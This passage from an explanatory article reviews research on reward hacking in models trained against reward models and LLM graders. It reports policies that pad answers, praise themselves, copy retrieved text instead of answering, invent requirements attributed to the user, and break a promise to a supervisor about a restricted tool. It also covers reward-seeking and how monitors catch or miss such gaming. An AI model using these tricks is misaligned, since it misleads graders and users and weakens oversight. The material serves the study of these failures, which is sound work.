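More training data for the judge also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, judges of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference.

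Quality peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between the two judges' scores was almost the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty did not give the better trade-off between improvement and exploitation that developers hope for. The reference score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, so it worked like stopping the training early. It also raised the training judge's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between score and quality. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

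The formula from Gao and colleagues suggests that replacing the judge during training would help more. If developers divide the run into k equal stages and train a new judge on fresh comparisons at each stage, the predicted final gain increases by β × d × ln k. Four stages would add about 1.4 × β × d. This assumes that every new judge has the same α and β and that the distances add up across stages, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

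They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. The training judge learned from the starting policy's answers, and optimisation produces answers increasingly unlike them. On this account, a larger judge has a smaller β because it scores unfamiliar answers more accurately. But the experiment doesn't separate this cause from others, and a different property of the judge's errors can also make quality stop rising.

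### When rare errors are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that whether a KL penalty can protect quality depends on how common very large errors are. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

Suppose a policy copies the starting model exactly, except that one time in 100 it gives an answer that the judge overrates by 100 points. This raises the average score by about one point without improving quality. The policy could get the same gain by exploiting a 10-point error one time in 10, or a 10,000-point error one time in 10,000. The table gives each policy's KL divergence from the starting model for two judges. The first has heavy-tailed errors, and the chance that it overrates an answer from the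 starting model by at least t points is 1/t³. The second has normal errors with variance 1.

| Size of error | How often the policy exploits it | KL divergence, heavy-tailed errors | KL divergence, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 5,000 |

KL divergence depends on how often the policy gives the unusual answer, multiplied by the logarithm of how much likelier that answer has become. With heavy-tailed errors, the frequency falls faster than the logarithm grows, so a policy can exploit larger errors with less KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The true quality of these policies can be no better than the starting model's. The paper calls this catastrophic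 Goodhart.

When the judge's errors are normally distributed, the penalty for exploiting rare mistakes outweighs the gain in score. The model can raise its score with less penalty by shifting slightly towards all the higher-scoring answers, many of which really are better. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

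The proof for heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, which might still bring real improvement. They are more worried about systems that adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed level. The policy can then keep raising its score by exploiting larger and larger errors, and quality may fall as a result.

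A bounded score prevents this failure, since an LLM grader that marks answers from 0 to 10 can't overrate one by 10,000 points. But limiting a score can cause harm. Investment returns are heavy-tailed, and capping an AI trader's reward at a fixed maximum removes its incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

Heavy tails are also a problem for best-of-n. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if quality is bounded and errors are independent of it, the shape of the error distribution determines how the average quality of the winning answer changes as n grows. With normal errors, it keeps rising towards the maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exactly exponentially, it levels off above the starting average. With heavier tails, it eventually returns to the average quality of a randomly chosen answer, because the winner is the answer with the most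 extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the tail of the error determines whether further optimisation is merely useless, which it calls weak Goodhart, or harmful, which it calls strong Goodhart.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

The evidence so far suggests that reward model scores don't have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to random text, and the scores that one of them gave to a chatbot's outputs. Most of their tests indicated light tails, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Their search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out rare, very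 large errors.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave the rewards heavy tails. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a small reward model, raising its scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping their sign. At the 8th power, a score of 1 stays at 1, 2 becomes 256 and 3 becomes 6,561, but the order of the answers doesn't change. During training on these stretched scores with a KL penalty, the policy's scores from a larger reference judge rose and then collapsed. So changing the gaps between a judge's scores can make it a worse training signal even when its ranking of answers stays the same.

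Zhang and colleagues then replaced KL divergence in the penalty with Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 2.4 for the 10-point error, 4.6 for the 100-point error and 9.2 for the 10,000-point error, so the penalty for exploiting rarer errors rises instead of falling. With this penalty, the reference score in their runs typically rose and levelled off instead of collapsing. This is encouraging, but they gave every penalty the same weight, and Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the benefit may have come from a stronger penalty rather than a better kind of penalty.

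### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors, heavy tails don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that errors depend on quality. (They allow that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have had heavier tails than the open ones.)

In one example, the judge is right on average at every level of quality, and any errors at that level are normally distributed. True quality has mean 0 and variance 1. The judge scores answers with a quality above 1 or below −1 exactly right, but adds noise with variance 4 to the middling answers. An answer that scores 2 then has an expected quality of about 0.9, while an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of only about 0.3. Excellent answers make up about 40% of those that score 2, but less than 1% of those that score 4. The rest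 are middling answers whose scores were raised by noise. A real judge might behave like this if it were reliable on conventional answers and erratic on strange ones.

Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can do worse than random choice if the judge's noise is largest for bad answers, even when that noise is normally distributed. In simulations of this kind, quality declined in four of six settings, and in one of those four the judge still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly. High accuracy on ordinary pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that best-of-n will improve quality, because best-of-n depends on the very top of the ranking. With 64 answers, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of the judge's scores.

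Gui and colleagues also looked for declines in real data, using 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers and 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked when the judge chose between two answers and was 6 percentage points lower with 32. Three other reward models lowered the share from the start. One of them was Nemotron-340B, which lowered it by 8 points despite being by far the largest of the four, so size alone doesn't protect a judge.

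Best-of-n with a few dozen answers therefore seems fairly safe outside code, at least on tasks like these. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) supports this in theory. It proves that best-of-n is optimal for winning comparisons if the developer chooses n well, although performance can fall when n is too large. These results don't show that reinforcement learning is equally safe, because choosing among 32 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only 2.5 from the starting model, which wrote all 32.

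### How much preference data buys

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a judge more robust, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, then the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

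√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The argument treats each possible answer's quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. The best of 2M draws is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average, so no way of training the judge can achieve a larger gain. The KL limit separately restricts the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, and the lower of the two limits applies.

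Adding data therefore has sharply diminishing returns. By this formula, the ceiling is at most 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises this bound by little more than a third.

The formula also changes how a developer should choose a KL limit. Gao and colleagues show that too much optimisation is harmful, but give no rule for adjusting the limit as the dataset grows. According to Aouad and colleagues, the limit should grow in line with ln M, rising by about 0.7 each time the number of comparisons doubles. For best-of-n, this means increasing n roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A fixed limit may be far too loose for a small dataset or waste much of the information in a large one.

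Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reference judge and smaller judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the smaller judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and had them select from 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They then recorded the highest reference score that any n achieved. For the smallest judge, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The fit remained good when random errors changed about a third of the labels.

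This is strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain ln M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest judge, and fit slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger judges with clean labels, √(ln M) fit significantly better. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, going from two prompts to 1,000, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts.

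The formula gives a ceiling on the gain, and the ceiling is flat once K exceeds ln M. It doesn't predict how quickly quality falls when a developer optimises too far, so Gao and colleagues' curves are still needed. Aouad and colleagues imitated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring answers among the 8,192 that the starting model had written. They didn't train a policy or use human preferences. In real training, a policy can learn to produce answers that the starting model would almost never write, where a judge has had the least chance to learn what good answers look like.

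## What does a model learn to do when a language model grades it?

A policy in training never sees its judge's instructions or a list of the judge's weaknesses. Reinforcement learning can still find a bias that nobody has pointed out if a few of the policy's answers happen to show the feature the judge favours.

Suppose a grader gives a bonus to any answer that praises itself, and 1% of the policy's answers do so. If the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, about 15% of prompts will get at least one self-praising answer. Those answers tend to outscore the others for the same prompt, so training reinforces them, and later rounds contain more self-praise to reinforce.

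The growth is very slow at first. In a simple model where one parameter controls how often the feature appears, and the feature always brings the same advantage in score, its frequency p grows at a rate proportional to

p² × (1 − p)²

Training can reinforce a rare feature only in the few answers that contain it, and each update changes a very low probability by only a tiny amount. If a feature takes 100 steps to grow from 10% to 50% of answers, it would take about 800 steps starting from 1% and about 7,600 starting from 0.1%. The run that starts at 1% takes about 700 of its 800 steps to reach 10%, so a developer would see little change for a long time and then a surge. Real policies have billions of parameters, but some real runs have roughly this shape.

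Policies can find more elaborate weaknesses too. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate flaws, including ones that involve proxy metrics and self-evaluation. Models trained on these games often learned to exploit the flaws without being instructed to.

### The biases available to exploit

The most familiar bias is a preference for longer answers, and the padded lists that fooled GPT-3.5 in 2023 were an early case. Judges can also favour a flattering or reassuring tone, claims that the answer is complete or excellent, and particular layouts or phrases. Some favour their own writing. Judges that compare two answers may prefer the one they read first (position bias). According to Wang and colleagues, developers who trained models on rubric scores have reported length bias, self-praise and flattery in their own runs.

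A judge's bias matters in training only if the policy can exploit it. A policy can't control whether the judge reads its answer first or second, so position bias gives it nothing to learn if the order is random. But it has complete control over the answer's length, tone and layout, and over whether the answer praises itself.

### Adding a known bias to a judge

It is hard to study these biases in an ordinary training run, because a real judge has many of them at once. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), the set-up behind the self-praise experiment described earlier. It adds one known bias at a time and tracks its effect separately, using the model Qwen3.5-27B as two judges. One scores each answer against a rubric, and the other only checks whether the answer contains a chosen feature. The policy's reward is

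reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The rubric score serves as the clean score, but it is clean only in that nobody has added a bias to it. Qwen3.5-27B may have biases of its own.

The four features were particular words, blessing phrases (the tone bias), self-praise and a strict three-part format. Wang and colleagues tried each one on two datasets, the medical prompts of HealthBench and the instruction-following tasks of VerInstruct, which made eight runs. The policy was always Qwen3-4B. Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking:

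| Dataset | Favoured feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No hacking | – |
| HealthBench | Three-part format | No hacking | – |

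They define the start of hacking as the step at which the bonus has added about 0.1 to the average reward and roughly a fifth of the top-scoring answers show the feature. Because any such thresholds are arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the step that came up most often. The combinations gave similar steps for most runs, but for the three-part format they ranged from step 301 to step 443 because the policy adopted the format gradually.

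### Why some biases surface early

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature tended to accompany good answers before hacking began. It uses answers from the first 60 steps and counts an answer as good if its clean score is above 0.5:

odds ratio = odds of the feature among good answers / odds of the feature among bad answers

If 10% of good answers and 17% of bad ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.111 and 0.205, and the odds ratio is 0.54. A ratio of 1 means a feature is equally common in good and bad answers.

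Within each dataset, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the clean score makes the habits of good answers more common, so a feature that accompanies those habits spreads with them. When a feature appears mostly in bad answers, their low scores reduce the advantage from the bonus. For example, if self-praising answers scored 0.3 lower than others on the rubric, a bonus of 0.5 would give them a net advantage of only 0.2. The order was the same when the researchers repeated some runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

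However, this pattern rests on six runs, and self-praise accounts for both of the lowest ratios. Qwen3-4B may have praised itself very rarely at the start. The odds ratio doesn't measure rarity, since a feature has a ratio of 1 whether it appears in 0.1% of both good and bad answers or in half of both. Rarity may also be why two of the runs showed no hacking, and hacking might have appeared in them with more training.

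If the odds ratio does matter, the biases a policy exploits first will be the hardest to recognise. Thorough answers are often long, and considerate ones often end with reassurance, so an early rise in length or reassurance could look like progress.

Once hacking had begun, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the favoured feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was again the three-part format, and the researchers suspected that Qwen3-4B had trouble producing it. They tested this by asking the model directly for each feature, 300 times. It succeeded in 100% of trials for particular words, 99% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for the format. The size of the bonus made little difference to how fast the format spread. Its share of the top-scoring answers took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% whether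 the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

A single slow case is weak evidence for a general rule. If the rule holds, a more capable policy would exploit complicated biases sooner, because it could produce the required pattern as soon as it came across it. Wang and colleagues tested mainly Qwen3-4B, a small model, so their results don't settle whether more capable policies do this.

### What the biases cost

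HealthBench measured the medical models, and IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, measured those trained on VerInstruct:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score | IFBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Clean score only | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Clean score + bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Clean score + bonus for tone | 43.2 | – |
| Clean score + bonus for three-part format | – | 27.3 |
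| Clean score + bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Training with the clean judge raised scores by 4.6 points on HealthBench and 1.6 on IFBench. Training with a biased judge could still be better than no training. When the judge gave a bonus for particular words, the medical model kept about a third of the gain, although its 0.4-point gain with the tone bonus could easily be chance. Rewarding self-praise did much more damage, and on IFBench all three biases left the model worse than before training.

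Another LLM grader may not detect the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an LLM to compare answers, the VerInstruct model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained on the clean score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's grader shares some of the preferences the hacked models learned to satisfy. However, the medical model trained to praise itself scored lower on Arena-Hard than its clean counterpart, 8.5 compared with 10.6.

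A developer with an ordinary judge can't see the bonus as a separate number, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could find the start of hacking from the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed, writes code to count it, and narrows down when the change began. Using Qwen3.5-plus, it detected hacking in all six hacked runs and placed the start within 16 steps of the reference point in five of them. For the sixth, the three-part format, its estimate was 82 steps late.

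The same model did much worse as a simple monitor that read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time. It missed the hacking in three of the six runs, even though it could also read the policy's reasoning. An answer that ends with self-praise doesn't look very strange on its own, but it does when hardly any answers ended that way 400 steps earlier. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without hacking.

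### When copying beats answering

A policy can also exploit what a judge doesn't check. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from relevant documents that a system looks up. Developers often grade these answers with a reference-free judge, which has no correct answer to compare them with. RAGAS Faithfulness, for instance, checks whether the retrieved text supports an answer's claims. A passage copied word for word from that text is fully supported, even if it doesn't answer the question.

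Nagori trained models on easily computed word-based measures that stood in for these judges' criteria, and many of the resulting policies copied heavily. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, the original model was right 51% of the time, while policies trained with the pipeline's own trainer averaged 21%, counting only answers that a policy stated itself. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more were usually less accurate (correlation −0.74).

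Penalising bad formatting, a common defence against gaming, increased copying in a controlled experiment that Nagori ran with six matched random seeds. The copy rate was 0.99 with a format penalty that levelled off at a maximum, and 0.27 when the only fix was a cleaning step. Perhaps the penalty removed one easy way to raise the score, leaving copying as the next easiest.

The judge's average score would have hidden part of the problem because it leaves out answers that received no score. RAGAS Faithfulness returned no score for 28–41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the original model's answers to the same questions. The remaining answers may not be representative of what those policies wrote.

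Some gaming did little harm. Policies that repeated the question inside a tag were as accurate as before, and those that stated an answer before copying only cluttered their output. Accuracy fell when the copied text replaced the answer. The copying appeared in three model families. It also appeared on papers published after the models' training data ended, so memorised text can't explain it.

This is indirect evidence about LLM graders, since the reward came from word-based measures. A grader that also checked whether the answer addressed the question might have discouraged copying. But Nagori notes that a reference-free judge would rate the copied answers as highly faithful, so using that judge as the only reward could well have encouraged copying too.

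### Particular tricks or a general aim?

A policy can learn particular tricks, such as self-praise and copying, without any notion of a grader. It might instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and then do that, whatever it is. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. If a developer repairs the judge so that it no longer rewards a trick, further training can gradually remove the trick. But a reward-seeker would move on to the judge's remaining errors, and might behave quite differently where it expected no grading.

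Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that follows its developer's intentions, because both do the same thing whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks in which the grader rewards one style of code and the developer prefers another. A second copy learned the reverse. For a style f, such as writing Python loops in a compact form called a list comprehension, they calculated

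grader gap = rate of f when the grader favours it and the developer opposes it − rate of f when the grader opposes it and the developer favours it

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the developer has a negative gap. Without the developer's opposing preference, a model might assume that users wanted the grader's preferred style.

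Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models can recognise that as a test. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives an example in which a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The main experiment used checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run, so they had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

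A second experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then giving it a task that required the tool. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% after learning that it rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when it believed that honesty would score well.

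The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. That version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned the cheating less thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, each to please either users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model had been trained to please.

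The o3 results come from a single training run, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The invented documents were about graders for tasks with checkable results, so it is unclear whether training on an LLM grader's opinion of medical advice or essays has the same effect.

The effect does not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but did not find it. This was a course project, so it is modest evidence that such training does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

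Differences in the variety of their training might explain why o3 and Olmo differ, though nobody has shown this. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose there are 1,000 training environments, each with its own exploitable trick. Each trick can be reinforced only in its own environment, but the habit of working out what the grader wants can be reinforced in all of them. That habit could therefore start out 1,000 times rarer than each trick and still receive as much reinforcement.

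We also can't tell from high reward which motivation produced it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as selecting among patterns of thought, and says the outcome depends partly on how likely each pattern was beforehand. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would all score well, and says it is "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

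Arguments of this kind have been mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It could help show whether a rise in reward-seeking comes from the judge's errors, the mix of tasks or something else. But researchers can measure the pressure on a trait only if they can tell which outputs show it, and a reward-seeker's outputs may look exactly like those of a model that is trying to do the task well.

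## Do stronger judges, reasoning judges or panels of judges stop the gaming?

A developer whose policy has learned to exploit its judge could switch to a larger judge, one that reasons before scoring, or a panel of judges. In experiments so far, each of these can delay or reduce the gaming, but none reliably stops it. The most effective defence makes the judge work out its own answer first, which requires a task whose answers software can compare.

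### Larger judges delay the gaming

Gao and colleagues' larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with LLM graders. They had gpt-oss-120b score answers from 0 to 9, then used about 164,000 of these scored examples to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters as judges. Some judges gave a score straight away. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and wrote out their reasoning before scoring.

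These judges then supplied the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored each policy's answers to 1,000 separate prompts at intervals during training.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with that judge and the Llama policy, and the hacking appeared in every run. It also appeared when they gave the judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt.

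All these judges were much smaller than gpt-oss-120b, so these runs don't show whether a judge of that size would resist gaming. The runs with reasoning judges are more informative, because they produced outputs that fooled gpt-oss-120b.

### The promise of reasoning judges

On fixed tests, reasoning clearly makes a judge better. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Letting the 4-billion-parameter model reason raised its average accuracy from 79% to 90% and took less than twice the computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead gained only 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation. (Reasoning was not always the best aid. On safety questions, a rubric helped this model more.)

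The reasoning judge was also harder to distract. Jayarao and colleagues inserted irrelevant cues, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, and padded some of the worse answers. When the model reasoned, its verdicts were more consistent in every test. With padded answers, its consistency rose from 74% to 83%. But nobody trained a policy against these judges, so none of the answers had been optimised to fool them.

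When Liu and colleagues trained policies against reasoning judges, the results at first looked excellent. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b didn't collapse but rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

More reasoning also gave better scores. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge, which wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens (short pieces of text) before giving a score. Policies trained with the 43-token judge reached high training scores soonest and hacked more severely than those trained with the 200-token judge. On average, neither judge worked as well as the 982-token one. Judge size mattered too. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still declined, but less than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

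### What the high scores rewarded

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge got its scores with the refusals under invented rules described earlier, along with self-praise made to look as if it came from outside the answer. Liu and colleagues found this approach in all 100 outputs they inspected. The late surge in the reference score probably came when the policy learned it.

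Liu and colleagues had already instructed the judge to look for answers crafted to win a high score and to mark them down, after seeing such answers in early experiments. They then rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The outputs also fooled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. It scored lower on the benchmark's hard prompts, at 39.1%, and the policies that started from the two Qwen models did not match its results.

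Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. In its outputs, the policy invented requirements that its own answer met and presented them as part of the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine and marked down the other answer for ignoring them.

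### Why agreement on a fixed test didn't predict the outcome

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores agreed with those of gpt-oss-120b on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied here by 100, so that 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. All the judges in the table were trained on scores from gpt-oss-120b:

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' reference scores |
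|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Hacking, then decline |
| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Hacking, then decline |
| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Hacking, then decline |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | Hacking, then decline |

The judge with the highest agreement still led to hacking, and the two 4-billion-parameter judges had opposite results even though their agreement differed by less than a point. The judges "without imitation" had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. They were rewarded for matching gpt-oss-120b's reference scores but were never trained on the reasoning behind those scores.

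Agreement was a poor guide partly because the test examples were ordinary answers from other language models, which nobody had optimised against a judge. Suppose a judge badly overrates one kind of answer that makes up 1 in 1,000 ordinary outputs. A random test set of 738 examples has about an even chance of containing no such answers, and one or two would barely change the agreement score. But a policy can learn to give that kind of answer to every prompt.

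Agreement also doesn't show whether two judges make the same mistakes on unusual answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning judges succeeded because they had access to the reasoning of the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, which was essential. But by imitating the reference judge, they may also have picked up its weaknesses, so that answers that fooled them would probably fool it too. An untrained Qwen3-4B reasoning judge produced only limited gains in the reference score, which fits either explanation.

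### When the reference judge is wrong too

The experiment shows a general weakness in treating a learned reference judge as ground truth. If the training judge's score rises while the reference judge's score falls, the most likely explanation is that the policy has exploited the training judge. If both scores rise, the outputs may have improved, or both judges may be overrating them. Such experiments are therefore better evidence that a judge fails than that a remedy works.

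Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a milder version of the problem. They assessed policies with two reference judges: a large reward model trained on the same human preferences as the training judges, and PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences. PaLM 2's verdicts revealed more reward hacking. A reference judge with a different training history is therefore a better check, although GPT-4.1's verdicts on the Llama policy show that it may not be enough.

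A task with known answers avoids this problem. A researcher can train a policy on a judge's verdicts alone, then compare the policy's answers with the known ones to measure how often they are correct.

### A hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, did this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training problem and judged them without seeing the answer key. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou calls this self-play. A separate program compared the final answers with the key, but training did not use its results.

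On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The result was consistent across three runs.

The wrong answers had become more convincing. On a sample of 128 problems, Zhou found that the original judge, kept unchanged, accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before self-play and 89% afterwards. This share is the judge's false-positive rate (1 minus its specificity). The newly accepted answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones in a control experiment, the judge's scores were not inflated and accuracy rose by about three points, so the inflation came from the judge's reward and not the training algorithm.

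Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the policy answer in a restricted format that suppressed its reasoning. This was deliberate, since the gap between pass rate and accuracy depends on how often the policy is wrong:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. When 20% of answers were correct, Zhou measured a gap of 0.74, out of a possible 0.80. When the policy could reason freely and got 84% right, the gap was only 0.09. A judge can therefore look reliable on easy problems but fail badly when the same policy works at the limit of its ability, where a developer is also least able to notice the failure.

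The effect can occur without training. In a separate test on programming problems, Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each problem and choose among them. With more programs to choose from, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the share of programs that worked grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, self-play produced inflation in only three of five runs.

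### Why panels help only when errors are independent

Suppose each of three judges accepts 20% of wrong answers, and an answer passes only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, a wrong answer passes 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose the judges share a weakness, so that 10% of wrong answers fool all three, and each judge independently accepts one in nine of the rest. Each judge still accepts 20% of wrong answers in total, but the panel accepts

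0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ = 0.101

or about 10%. Even a hundred judges with the same weakness would accept 10%. Nearly all the panel's remaining errors come from the shared weakness, so those are the errors that training would reinforce. If the policy learns to make all its wrong answers of that kind, every one will pass.

Real judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

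effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

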